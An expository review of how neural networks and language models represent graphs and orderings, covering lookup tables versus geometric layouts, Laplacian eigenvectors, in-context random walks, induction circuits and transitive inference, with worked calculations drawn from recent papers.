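In Gemma-2B, the right angles appear only after whitening. Whitening relies on the output vectors, so Park and colleagues do not establish the geometry of earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method also can't handle names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. It proposes a linear method for such cases in intermediate layers, where a model would have to represent the taxonomy to use it in working out an answer.

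## Graphs learned from their edges

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Taxonomies, railway networks and family trees are all graphs, and the distance between two nodes is again the number of links on the shortest route. Researchers can invent a graph and show a neural network only its links, one pair of neighbours at a time. These pairs don't include the distance between unlinked nodes, so if the network's vectors reflect that distance, the network must have combined the links into a larger structure.

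A network can learn a graph's links during training, which stores them in its weights, or receive them in its prompt after training. The evidence that networks build and use a layout of the whole graph is considerably better for links stored in weights.

### A lookup table or a layout

Suppose six nodes form a ring, each linked to the next and the last to the first. A network can memorise the six links without any layout. It gives each node $u$ a vector $\Phi(u)$ of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and stores the links in a single matrix:

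$$W=\sum_{(u,v)\ \text{linked}}\Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top .$$

The score for predicting $v$ after $u$ is $\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$, which is 1 if the two nodes are linked and 0 if they aren't. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call this associative memory, in which the node vectors are arbitrary labels and $W$ is a lookup table.

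In its simplest form, geometric memory needs no table. The score is the dot product $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, so the positions of the vectors have to encode the links. If the six nodes lie in order on a circle of radius 1, every pair gets a graded score, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

| Links between the nodes | Score from the lookup table | Score from the circle | Straight-line distance on the circle |
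|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Like the ring of months, the circle keeps the order of the distances but not their proportions. Each node also scores highest with itself, which is a flaw because no node links to itself.

### The path-star task

A layout should help most with questions that take several steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one central node. Given the node at the end of a path, the network has to list the path's nodes from the centre outwards. The first node after the centre is the hardest to find, because each later node is a single link from the one before it. With 1,000 paths, a random guess at that first node has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

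A network with only a lookup table would have to step back from the end node one neighbour at a time, up to ten times, before producing any output. Learning this from final answers alone should be extremely hard, because a procedure that gets nine of ten steps right scores no better than one that gets none right. Earlier researchers designed the task so that networks trained on next-token prediction would fail at it. When the graph is in the prompt, these networks fail even if the graph is tiny.

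Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained networks on one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes, made of paths that share only a central node. The training data contained every link in both directions and, for 75% of the end nodes, the first node on the path from the centre. Since the paths don't otherwise overlap, these answers give no direct information about the remaining 25%. A transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, both predicted the first node for those held-out end nodes with up to 100% accuracy. An end node's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of first nodes on other paths. Networks failed when their embeddings were frozen, which prevented a layout from forming in them.

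This is good evidence that networks combine links into a larger structure and use it to answer questions. It is weaker evidence that they encode distance, because the task requires only that nodes on the same path have similar representations. A network that grouped nodes by path, without recording their order along it, could still pick the correct neighbour of the centre.

### Why the usual explanations fail

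Both kinds of memory fit the training data perfectly, so why does a layout form? Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four plausible reasons.

| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training rewards multi-step answers | The layout also formed in networks trained only on single links |
| The network has no room for a lookup table | On tiny graphs, the same networks fitted every link with their embeddings frozen |
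| Gradient descent finds a layout sooner | On a tiny path-star graph, the lookup table formed in 2 training steps and the layout in about 100 |
| A layout is much more compact | On rings and path-stars, the lookup table is at most twice as complex, in bits or in the size of the weights |

Networks trained only on single links could later learn the first-node task and do well on unseen paths, so their layout was usable as well as visible in a plot. The layout also formed without regularisation, which penalises large weights or switches off random units during training, so regularisation doesn't explain it.

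The evidence on capacity is most direct for the tiny graphs. For the large ones, Noroozizadeh and colleagues rely on a theoretical result that a layer with $m$-dimensional embeddings can store roughly $m^2$ associations. With $m$ about 400, that is about 160,000 associations, more than the roughly 100,000 links in a path-star graph of 50,000 nodes, counting each direction separately. The argument about compactness covers only sparse graphs, which have about as many links as nodes. In a dense graph, a layout can be far smaller than a list of links, so compactness may still matter for much of what language models learn.

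### The slow waves on a ring

There is a better account of what the layout is. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a minimal network that has only an embedding for each node and scores pairs by their dot product, which leaves no place for a lookup table of the usual kind. On small graphs, its embeddings settled on the leading nontrivial eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. This is the matrix $L=D-A$, where $A$ has a 1 for each linked pair and $D$ lists each node's number of links on its diagonal. For any list $v$ of values, one per node,

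$$v^\top L\,v=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore changes little between neighbours. On the ring of six, a wave that goes up and down $k$ times, $v_i=\cos(60^\circ k\,i)$, gives

$$(Lv)_i=2v_i-v_{i-1}-v_{i+1}=\big(2-2\cos(60^\circ k)\big)\,v_i ,$$

so its eigenvalue is 0, 1, 3 or 4 for $k=0,1,2,3$. The constant wave, $k=0$, gives every node the same value and is useless. The next slowest, $k=1$, comes as a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue. Using these two as coordinates puts the six nodes on a circle, with neighbours side by side. Co-occurrence statistics produced the same kind of waves for the months.

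For a path-star with three paths of two nodes each, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.38, and it too has two eigenvectors. They place the centre at the origin and the paths 120 degrees apart, with each path's first node 1 unit out and its end node 1.62 units out in the same direction. To find the first node from an end node, a network only has to choose the centre's neighbour that lies in the same direction. This works for paths of any length, so a ten-step search can become a one-step comparison.

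Slow waves carry information about distant nodes because they persist when steps are chained together. If staying put also counts as a step on the ring, the matrix of single steps is $A+I$, with eigenvalues 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1. Its fourth power counts the four-step routes between nodes and has eigenvalues 81, 16, 16, 0, 0 and 1. The two slow waves therefore contain nearly all the information that distinguishes one node from another after four steps.

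Nobody has fully explained why training keeps so few waves. The minimal network had 100 numbers per node, more than the number of nodes, but it used only two dimensions to represent a ring. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observe that the faster waves fade during training, and they partially prove why. However, the minimal network can't show why a network learns a layout instead of a lookup table, because it cannot store a lookup table.

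Transformers produce messier layouts, possibly because they also store some links in a lookup table. Some of these layouts have a zigzag, in which neighbours are far apart and nodes two links apart are close together. On the ring, the zigzag is the fastest wave, $k=3$, which alternates between +1 and −1. It fixes the flaw that nodes score highest with themselves. Subtracting half the product of two nodes' zigzag values from their circle score changes the scores at 0, 1, 2 and 3 links to 0.5, 1, −1 and −0.5. Neighbours now score highest, but the scores no longer fall steadily with distance.

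A zigzag could mislead anyone who compares distance matrices. If it forms a third coordinate that alternates between +1 and −1, neighbours are 2.24 apart, while nodes two links apart are only 1.73 apart. A linear readout still recovers the circle exactly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the zigzag usually disappears when the training data also links each node to itself.

### Random walks in a prompt

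Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a language model can build a layout of a graph from one reading of a prompt, rather than by changing its weights over many training steps. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. The prompt consisted only of the words visited in a random walk between neighbours on the grid. For words arranged in a ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most.

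After several hundred words, the plots showed the grid or the ring. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. Their activations were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite by layer 26. On the grid, the centre was wider than the edges, apparently because a random walk visits central words more often.

Park and colleagues measured the match by Dirichlet energy, the total squared distance between the vectors of linked words:

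$$E(H)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for linked words and 0 otherwise. For six nodes in order on a circle of radius 1, each link has squared length 1 and the sum counts it twice, so the energy is 12. Placing the nodes on the same circle in random order gives 28.8 on average. The energy also falls if all vectors simply shrink, and is zero if they coincide. Dividing by the same sum over all pairs, linked or not, removes the effect of scale, and gives 0.17 for the correct order and an average of 0.40 for random ones.

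The energy in Llama's activations fell as the prompt grew longer, and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly minimises this energy. They prove that vectors with the lowest possible energy, provided they don't collapse, vary most along the leading nontrivial eigenvectors of the Laplacian. A plot of the two directions of greatest variation should then show a ring graph as a circle, as in the networks trained on links.

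The walk contains no compass directions, so the layout may be rotated differently in each prompt. A coordinate probe fitted across prompts would then fail, but comparing distances within a single prompt would still work.

Park and colleagues also arranged the seven days of the week in a ring in scrambled order. In the model's activations, the usual weekly circle stayed in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new ring.

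### Copying earlier transitions

A model can predict a valid next word without any layout. If "sand" once followed "apple", then "sand" is a neighbour of "apple" and will be a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. Transformers have a well-known mechanism for this, the induction circuit. It combines previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the one after it, with induction heads, which use that information to find what followed the current word earlier on. (An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens.)

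*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) repeated the grid experiment and switched off selected attention heads. With no heads switched off, Llama gives about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours after 1,000 words.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
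| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

The fourth row is the most informative. Predictions got much worse although the grid was still there, so a visible grid is not enough for good predictions.

Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's average activation with those of its neighbours. He gave each grid position a random vector of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this mixing was enough for the grid to appear in a plot.

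The ring shows why this works and why such plots can mislead. Each node starts with a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and the average of its two neighbours' vectors is added to it. The resulting vectors are 1 apart for neighbours, 1.58 for nodes two links apart, and 1.73 for all other pairs. On a ring of 16, nodes three links apart are therefore as far from each other as nodes on opposite sides. A plot of the two strongest directions still shows a perfect circle, because mixing most strengthens the patterns that vary slowest around the ring, but these two directions hold only 37% of the variance. The plot looks like a map of the whole ring, although the full distances encode little more than which nodes are close together.

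Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. They calculated how accuracy would rise if a model copied perfectly once a word had appeared once or twice, and Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. This rules out a perfect copier, but real induction circuits may need many examples to become reliable. A better objection, which Arditi raises himself, is that previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. The layout itself isn't in dispute, and others have reproduced it, including jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*

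In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. With equal amounts of both, each layout was visible in its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other. They argue that copied transitions would have blended the two. But they found the directions with principal component analysis, which always gives perpendicular directions, and they leave comparing the layouts' angles to future work. Their normalised energy, for which lower is better, also rose slightly with more context in the ring experiment, from 0.785 to 0.828.

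Their interventions are more persuasive. They took the average difference between activations from grid and ring prompts and added it to activations from new ring prompts. This moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way from the ring's neighbours to the grid's. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Copying alone doesn't easily explain why one direction works across prompts.

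Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced the final activation in one prompt with the final activation from a prompt about the other graph. This raised the scores even of links that the first prompt had never shown. But the second prompt had presumably shown those links, so the transplanted activation could contain copied answers. They conclude that copying and some representation of the whole graph operate together. The evidence for copying is stronger so far, though the steering result suggests that the model also encodes which kind of graph it is reading.

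### Layouts that other tasks don't use

A model with a usable map of the grid should be able to answer new questions about it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. All four developed the expected layouts, judged by both energy and the correlation between activation distances and grid distances, but they mostly couldn't answer such questions.

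The model reliably chose a valid neighbour when the walk was part of its own reply and it only had to continue it. It did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and its reply began a few tokens later, although the layouts were equally good.

In the harder test, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On 4 by 4 grids, accuracy was about 40%. For rules that move one square, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would give 33%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule. Activations for the same words matched the grid less closely in the examples than during the walk.

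GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, write out their reasoning before answering. They and their smaller versions did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lepori and colleagues call the layouts that models learn from a prompt largely "inert".

Whether models use these layouts may depend on how the question is asked. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) builds prompts from several complete demonstrations, each with its own random walk and solved questions, and argues that these do get models to use the layouts. The questions ask for a node two steps away. The experiment excludes any question whose answer occurred exactly two words before or after the starting word in the walk, which prevents the simplest form of copying. Lepori and colleagues had also put solved examples first and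 saw little benefit, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

### Recombining activations from two prompts

Language models can answer some questions that depend on two links. If a large model is told that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, it can say that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The model might store the two links and combine them when asked, or it might assign each person a position in the family as it reads, so that Carol's activation already encodes "two generations below Alice".

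In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) distinguished these possibilities by building "mosaics", sets of activations assembled from two prompts. They tested 11 open models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of problem, including family trees, age orderings and biological interactions. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

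One mosaic was designed to test how a model stores a single relation. The main prompt was about Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and the other was about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve", held them fixed, and asked the model about Eve's family. If Eve's activations encoded "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as her mother. Instead, it treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, which had been Beth's role, so the activations must represent roles separately from names. In most settings the two representations add, so the change from one role to another is the same vector for every name.

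The mosaic for testing positions used two prompts that differed in the first relation:

1. Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol.
2. Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol.

Qin and colleagues compared two prompts, one in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter and one in which she is Alice's sister. They kept the first prompt's activations up to the second relation, then switched to the second prompt's. If Carol's activations encoded her position in the whole family, the model should have answered "sister". If they encoded only her link to Beth, the model should have combined that link with the first prompt's "Alice has daughter Beth" and answered "granddaughter". The answers generally matched the second prediction. Qin and colleagues conclude that models mainly store pairwise links and combine them when needed, without placing everyone in a global coordinate system.

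The exceptions were mostly in family trees, where some answers shifted towards what positions would predict and a few nearly matched that prediction. The activations for relation words also showed traces of the earlier relation. So models sometimes combine links in advance, but Qin and colleagues don't know what determines when they do.

They also edited a model's stored information that leads from a role back to a name. The model still said that Beth was Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. No single family tree allows both answers. This shows that looking up a role from a name and looking up a name from a role are separate operations. The roles themselves could still be positions, so the result isn't evidence against coordinates.

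The recombination experiments are stronger evidence than any plot, because they test whether changing the activations produces the predicted answer. However, each prompt contained only two links, which are easy to combine when needed. A layout would be more useful to a model that had read a thousand steps of a walk, and the mosaics don't test that case. The mosaic results fit the copying account of random walks, in which the model also works mainly from stored pairs.

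### Networks trained to navigate grids

A network trained from scratch on walks can learn a coordinate layout and use it. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture on walks through a million random 4 by 4 grids. Each node had a random two-letter name that changed from grid to grid, and the walks included compass directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The network therefore had to infer the layout of each new grid from the prompt, but the direction words meant the same thing in every grid.

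One network learned to predict the next steps of random walks. By layer 7 its activations formed a clear map, and at layer 8 a linear probe recovered the nodes' coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93. Layers 11 and 12 instead grouped nodes by the moves available from them. Each of the four corners formed its own cluster, edge nodes clustered with others that had the same available moves, and all the central nodes formed one cluster. The transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes also grouped intersections by legal moves. Both arrangements can evidently occur in one network, so what a researcher finds depends partly on the layer examined.

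To test whether the network used its map, Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activations for all earlier compass directions at a chosen layer. The network then had to complete a loop of 4 to 12 moves back to its starting point. Accuracy was close to zero when they erased the directions in early layers and 100% when they erased them at layer 8 or later. By that depth, where the coordinates also became most readable, the network had moved the information it needed elsewhere.

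Another network learned to find shortest paths after reading a walk that visited every node exactly once. It did this task perfectly but solved only 3.6% of straight paths across a 5 by 5 grid. Its activations did not form a clean map, and they were almost the same for nodes that mirror each other across the grid's central line. Its accuracy depended on the compass directions in every layer. Further training on prompts with random walks made it more flexible, but it still depended on those directions.

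Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since exploring a grid at random favors a general map and planning on regular walks favors shortcuts. But the tasks also differed. The first network had to predict every step of its walks, while the others received training feedback only on the shortest path. The network with further training was given random walks and still didn't switch to a map, so the task, or what the network had learned earlier, may matter as much as the walks.

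*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) separates position from prediction more cleanly. Its walkers have to reach a given endpoint after exactly 20 steps, and some have to avoid obstacles. The walker's position and the time determine the chances of every future, but predicting the next step often takes less information. For example, with certain obstacles, the walker has the same two available moves, with the same probabilities, at three different positions.

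In small transformers, a linear probe applied immediately after the first attention step could read the average move so far (position divided by number of steps), which attention can compute by averaging over earlier tokens. This early representation was almost the same for all the walkers. Later layers turned it into next-step probabilities, which differed between walkers. Recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and keep a running summary, predicted equally well on the same data, but their activations did not represent position separately from the next-step probabilities at any stage.

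## Orderings learned from adjacent pairs

Researchers can teach an ordering as they teach a graph, one pair of neighbours at a time, except that each pair has a direction. A learner might see only that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. Researchers then test it on a pair it never saw in training, such as B and D. Inferring that B beats D is called transitive inference.

A test of transitive inference needs at least five items. As *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains, a child who learns that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol can pick Alice over Carol without any inference, because Alice was always the taller one and Carol never was. Bryant and Trabasso avoided this in 1971 by teaching children the four adjacent pairs from a series of five rods, A to E. B and D each win one training comparison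 and lose one, so children can't choose between them by counting wins.

### Chains and number lines

A learner could answer by chaining from B to C and then from C to D, or by giving each item a position on a line and comparing the two positions. The two methods lead to opposite predictions about which pairs are hard. Suppose each step of a chain succeeds 95% of the time, and each position on the line has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one step.

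| Steps between the items | Correct by chaining | Correct by comparing positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 76% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 98% |
| 4 | 81% | 99.8% |

People and many animals show the second pattern, known as the symbolic distance effect. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys learning nine-item lists judged pairs six places apart, such as A and G, almost perfectly after one session, but still made many errors on neighbours. They also judged distant pairs faster. *Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex* found that distance strongly predicted monkeys' accuracy on seven-item lists, and that neurons in the parietal cortex fired according to the relative ranks of the two images on the screen.

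Learners also tend to do better on pairs that include the first or last item. Part of this effect can be explained without assuming that learners place the items on a line, since the first item, A, always wins and the last, E, always loses. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* gives another explanation, in which the learned ranks follow an S-shaped curve instead of being evenly spaced.

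### Why a penalty on length produces a line

Nothing in the training pairs requires a line, since a lookup table of four answers would fit them equally well. The usual explanation is that training prefers small vectors. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a simple version. Let $h_i$ be the vector for item $i$ and $w$ a fixed direction of length 1. The network compares the scores $s_i=w\cdot h_i$ and picks the item with the higher one. Training requires each item to beat the next by a margin of at least 1, and otherwise makes the vectors as short as possible:

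$$\min\ \sum_i\|h_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_A-s_B\ge1,\ \ s_B-s_C\ge1,\ \ s_C-s_D\ge1,\ \ s_D-s_E\ge1.$$

Any part of a vector perpendicular to $w$ adds length without changing a score, so the best solution has none. All five items therefore lie on one line, and only their scores remain to be found. A and E must be at least 4 apart, and two numbers that far apart have squares adding up to at least 8, which happens only at 2 and −2. B and D must be at least 2 apart, so their squares add up to at least 2, which happens only at 1 and −1. The square for C is at least 0. The total is therefore at least 10, and the only scores that reach it are

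$$s=(2,\ 1,\ 0,\ -1,\ -2).$$

The items are equally spaced, so the distances between their vectors are exactly proportional to their differences in rank, even though training compared only adjacent items. B beats D by 2 and A beats E by 4, which produces the distance effect. Adding 10 to every score would change no answer, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point, and the penalty places it in the middle of the ranking.

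Other learning rules give the same result. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues, 2026) applied ordinary least squares to a standard version of the task, with no assumption about order or transitivity. The fitted classifier generalised to untrained pairs and reproduced the distance effect, and applying it to single items gave their ranks.

### When the network can memorise pairs

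The argument assumes that the network scores each item separately and subtracts. A network that receives both items at once can also respond to the pair as a unit, and so memorise it. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, proved that separate scoring always gives transitive answers. For mixed representations, they found that one number determines the behaviour. It compares how similar the network's vectors are for the same pair ($\kappa_s$), for pairs that share an item in the same place ($\kappa_o$), and for pairs with nothing in common ($\kappa_d$):

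$$\alpha=1-2\,\frac{\kappa_o-\kappa_d}{\kappa_s-\kappa_d}.$$

If the vector for a pair is the sum of two item vectors, two pairs that share one item are half as similar as two identical pairs, and $\alpha=0$. If sharing an item doesn't make pairs more similar, $\alpha=1$ and the network is a lookup table that can't generalise. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, report that $\alpha$ is between 0 and 0.3 for typical networks with one hidden layer.

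For any value below 1, a network with fixed features and a trained linear readout still ranks the items correctly. On a trained pair, its output is the difference in rank plus a memorised correction. If the output must be exactly 1 for every trained pair, their formulas amount to choosing ranks $r_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i r_i^2+\frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\sum_i\big(1-(r_i-r_{i+1})\big)^2 .$$

The second sum is the penalty for memorising whatever the ranks leave unexplained. For five items and $\alpha=0.2$, the ranks are 0.91, 0.36, 0, −0.36 and −0.91. Memorisation keeps the order right but makes the outer gaps 1.5 times as wide as the inner ones, so the match is ordinal and no longer metric. The inner gaps shrink more because narrowing the gap between B and C moves both A and B towards zero, which reduces the penalty on large ranks more than narrowing the gap between A and B, which moves only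 A.

Training pairs that contradict the order do more damage. Suppose training also includes D beating B. With $\alpha=0.2$, the ranks of A to E become 0.61, −0.09, 0, 0.09 and −0.61, which reverses B, C and D by a small margin. The network still ranks A above E, and it answers all five trained pairs correctly because the memorised corrections outweigh the ranks. But Cheng and Lippl show that the reversal can spread in longer lists, where a large enough $\alpha$ or a strong enough penalty on the weights can make the last item before the contradictory stretch lose to the first item after it.

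They tested this on four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, further trained on invented results between sports teams and on poker hands. When the training data contained no exceptions to the ordering, the models generally ranked untrained pairs correctly, and for the sports teams they showed the distance and end-item effects. When the data included one exception to an ordering of nine items, the models remained reliable on pairs from the same side of the contradictory stretch. On pairs from opposite sides, some did well and others scored below 50%, as the theory predicts.

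The guarantee covers networks whose internal features stay fixed while the readout learns. Lippl and colleagues found that networks generalised poorly here when their features changed substantially during training, although such change helps on many other tasks. Training also minimises the size of these networks' weights, but it produces a local code for particular pairs. Whether a preference for small weights leads to generalisation therefore depends on which weights have to be small.

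### Small transformers trained on neighbours

Singh trained transformers with one layer and about 50,000 parameters on the neighbouring pairs of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested them on all the other pairs. The networks fitted the training pairs almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the items' embeddings collapsed towards a single line. For 15 items, position along the embeddings' direction of greatest variation had a correlation of 0.96 with true rank. Items farther apart in rank were also farther apart on the line, and the network's confidence was higher for those pairs even when it got every pair right.

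These figures come from the point in training when accuracy on the distant pairs peaked, so they are a best case. They are also better evidence that the order matches than that the distances do. If the spacing follows the same kind of curve as in Cheng and Lippl's theory, 15 perfectly ordered items would still have a correlation of 0.96 when the outermost gaps were more than six times as wide as the middle ones. Singh's plots show this pattern, with the end items stretched outwards and the middle items bunched together.

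Singh explains the stretching by noting that each end item occurs in only one training pair, so it can drift outwards with less penalty than the others. This doesn't follow from the proposition about the line, whose constraints already include each end item only once and whose only solution is equally spaced. Moving A from 2 to 2.5 would raise the sum of squared scores from 10 to 12.25. Because the scores are squared, a small outward move increases the sum most for the end items.

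The way the networks were trained better explains the stretching. Their loss has no fixed margin and falls smoothly as a gap widens, so training can leave a gap narrower if that shortens the vectors. Narrowing the middle gaps again shortens them the most. Such a network should have stretched ends even if it memorises nothing.

After the peak, the line became less straight and accuracy on distant pairs fell, although the penalty on weights stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the minimum-length account, under which training should end with the line. Singh notes that the account describes only the optimum and reduces the rest of the network to one fixed readout. A real transformer can also change its readout and its other layers, which may let it store neighbouring pairs with a lower weight penalty. Runs without the penalty never formed a line, so the penalty seems necessary for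 forming one.

The evidence from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is weaker. Singh ran digits, size adjectives and months through it and looked for a direction of high variation that followed their order. The correlation with the order was about 0.81 for digits, on the second-strongest direction, and 0.41 for months, which form a cycle. If 0.41 is the best of the three strongest directions, it is no better than chance, because the best of three unrelated directions would average about 0.41 for twelve items. The directions fitted to the three orders were nearly perpendicular, so there was no sign of a general axis for "more" and "less". Singh didn't test whether any of these directions affect the model's output.

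### Orders stored in weights and orders given in a prompt

All of these networks learned one order through many weight updates. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, compared this kind of learning with learning an order from the prompt. They trained small two-layer transformers on seven images of handwritten characters. In one condition, the order stayed fixed throughout training. In the other, every prompt had new images in a new order, listed all the neighbouring comparisons, and ended with one of those comparisons as the question.

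When the order was fixed, the network judged untrained pairs correctly more often than chance at every distance, and did better on distant pairs and pairs with an end item. Its activations for pairs were arranged by how far apart the two items were and which came first.

When the orders were given in the prompt, the network learned to find the matching comparison and copy its answer, using the same kind of induction circuit that may explain the grids in random-walk prompts. Copying was enough for neighbouring pairs, but the network was at chance on untrained pairs unless they included an end item. It could have learned to answer distant pairs, since networks that also trained on them did.

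Geerts and colleagues got a different result by first training a network on prompts containing examples of a linear function, which it had to infer and apply to a new input. When this network then received comparisons in a prompt, it judged distant pairs correctly, showed the distance effect, and lacked the induction circuit. Fitting a linear function to the comparisons is much the same calculation that produces the rank line, but here the network does it while reading the prompt. Whether a prompt produces a line therefore depends on what the network learned to do with prompts during pretraining.

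### Learners that use both methods

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, argue that people and language models use both geometric inference, which compares learned positions, and algebraic inference, which chains through stated relations. Learning positions takes many repetitions, but afterwards any comparison takes one step. Chaining works for relations the learner has just read, but takes longer for items far apart in the ordering. A learner should therefore use positions for familiar items and chaining for new ones.

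Forty people learned one order of seven pictures, with feedback. They compared those pictures more accurately when the two were farther apart in the order and no clues were on the screen. With new pictures and the neighbouring relations displayed, they were less accurate and slower when the two were farther apart. Transformers that Russin and colleagues had trained to write out reasoning steps showed the same reversal.

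Russin and colleagues also tested language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The familiar items included countries ordered by population, and the new ones were people's names ordered by height. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the order when the items were familiar, and fell with distance when they were new. This reversal is less expected in a language model than in a person, because the model processes every stated relation before answering and could in principle put all the items in order as it does so. Russin and colleagues speculate that a fixed number of layers limits how many relations the model can combine in one pass. They also acknowledge that earlier studies found the ordinary distance effect in language models for orders given in a prompt, so the reversal may depend on the materials.

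The two methods can conflict. When a prompt gave familiar items in reverse order, models that answered immediately were biased towards the real order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Written reasoning improved accuracy in 98 of the 110, and pairs further apart in the order needed more of it.

Their causal interventions separate the two methods more directly. They found the direction in the items' activations that encoded the familiar order, and erased each item's position along it at every layer. In the small transformers, this greatly reduced accuracy on familiar items and stopped the familiar order from influencing answers when the prompt reversed it, but had little effect on answers reached by reasoning. Switching off the two attention heads in each network that read the stated relations had the opposite effect. In Qwen3-32B, with US states ordered by population, erasing the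 direction and switching off 32 of the model's 4,096 heads gave the same pattern.

This is good evidence that models use the line for familiar orders. It shows that the answers depend on the items' positions but doesn't test the spacing between them. One could test the spacing by moving a single state along the line and checking whether its comparisons change one neighbour at a time. For orders stated in a prompt, the results agree with the recombination experiments on family trees, in which models mostly stored separate links.

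Training data influences which method a network learns. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 conflicting orders of the same items, each with its own cue. The networks learned positions when a few orders made up most of the data, chained when all 100 were equally common, and did both at intermediate levels. The methods also compete during learning, since networks did better on the untrained pairs of a fixed order if their relation-reading heads had been switched off while they learned it. Russin and colleagues compare this with a small 2006 study in which people did better on untrained pairs if they had learned the order under midazolam, a drug that impairs explicit memory.

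A network's behaviour alone may not reveal how it solves a task. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* found that networks that all generalised solved the task in different ways. One intuitive solution didn't match how people behaved in a large experiment.

### Joining two orders

Suppose a learner knows two separate orders, A over B over C and D over E over F. No comparison connects them, so a penalty on length centres each order on zero and gives both the scores 1, 0 and −1. These scores rank the items within each order correctly, but the scores of C and E can't be compared, because each order's zero was set separately. One more comparison, C over D, puts all of the first order above all of the second. The six scores should then be 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5.

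Training on the new pair alone doesn't join the orders when each item has its own score, because it changes only the scores of C and D. The smallest change that puts C's score 1 above D's moves C to 0.5 and D to −0.5. C is then above B and D is below E, which reverses two pairs learned earlier. To join the orders, a learner has to change the scores of items that aren't in the new pair.

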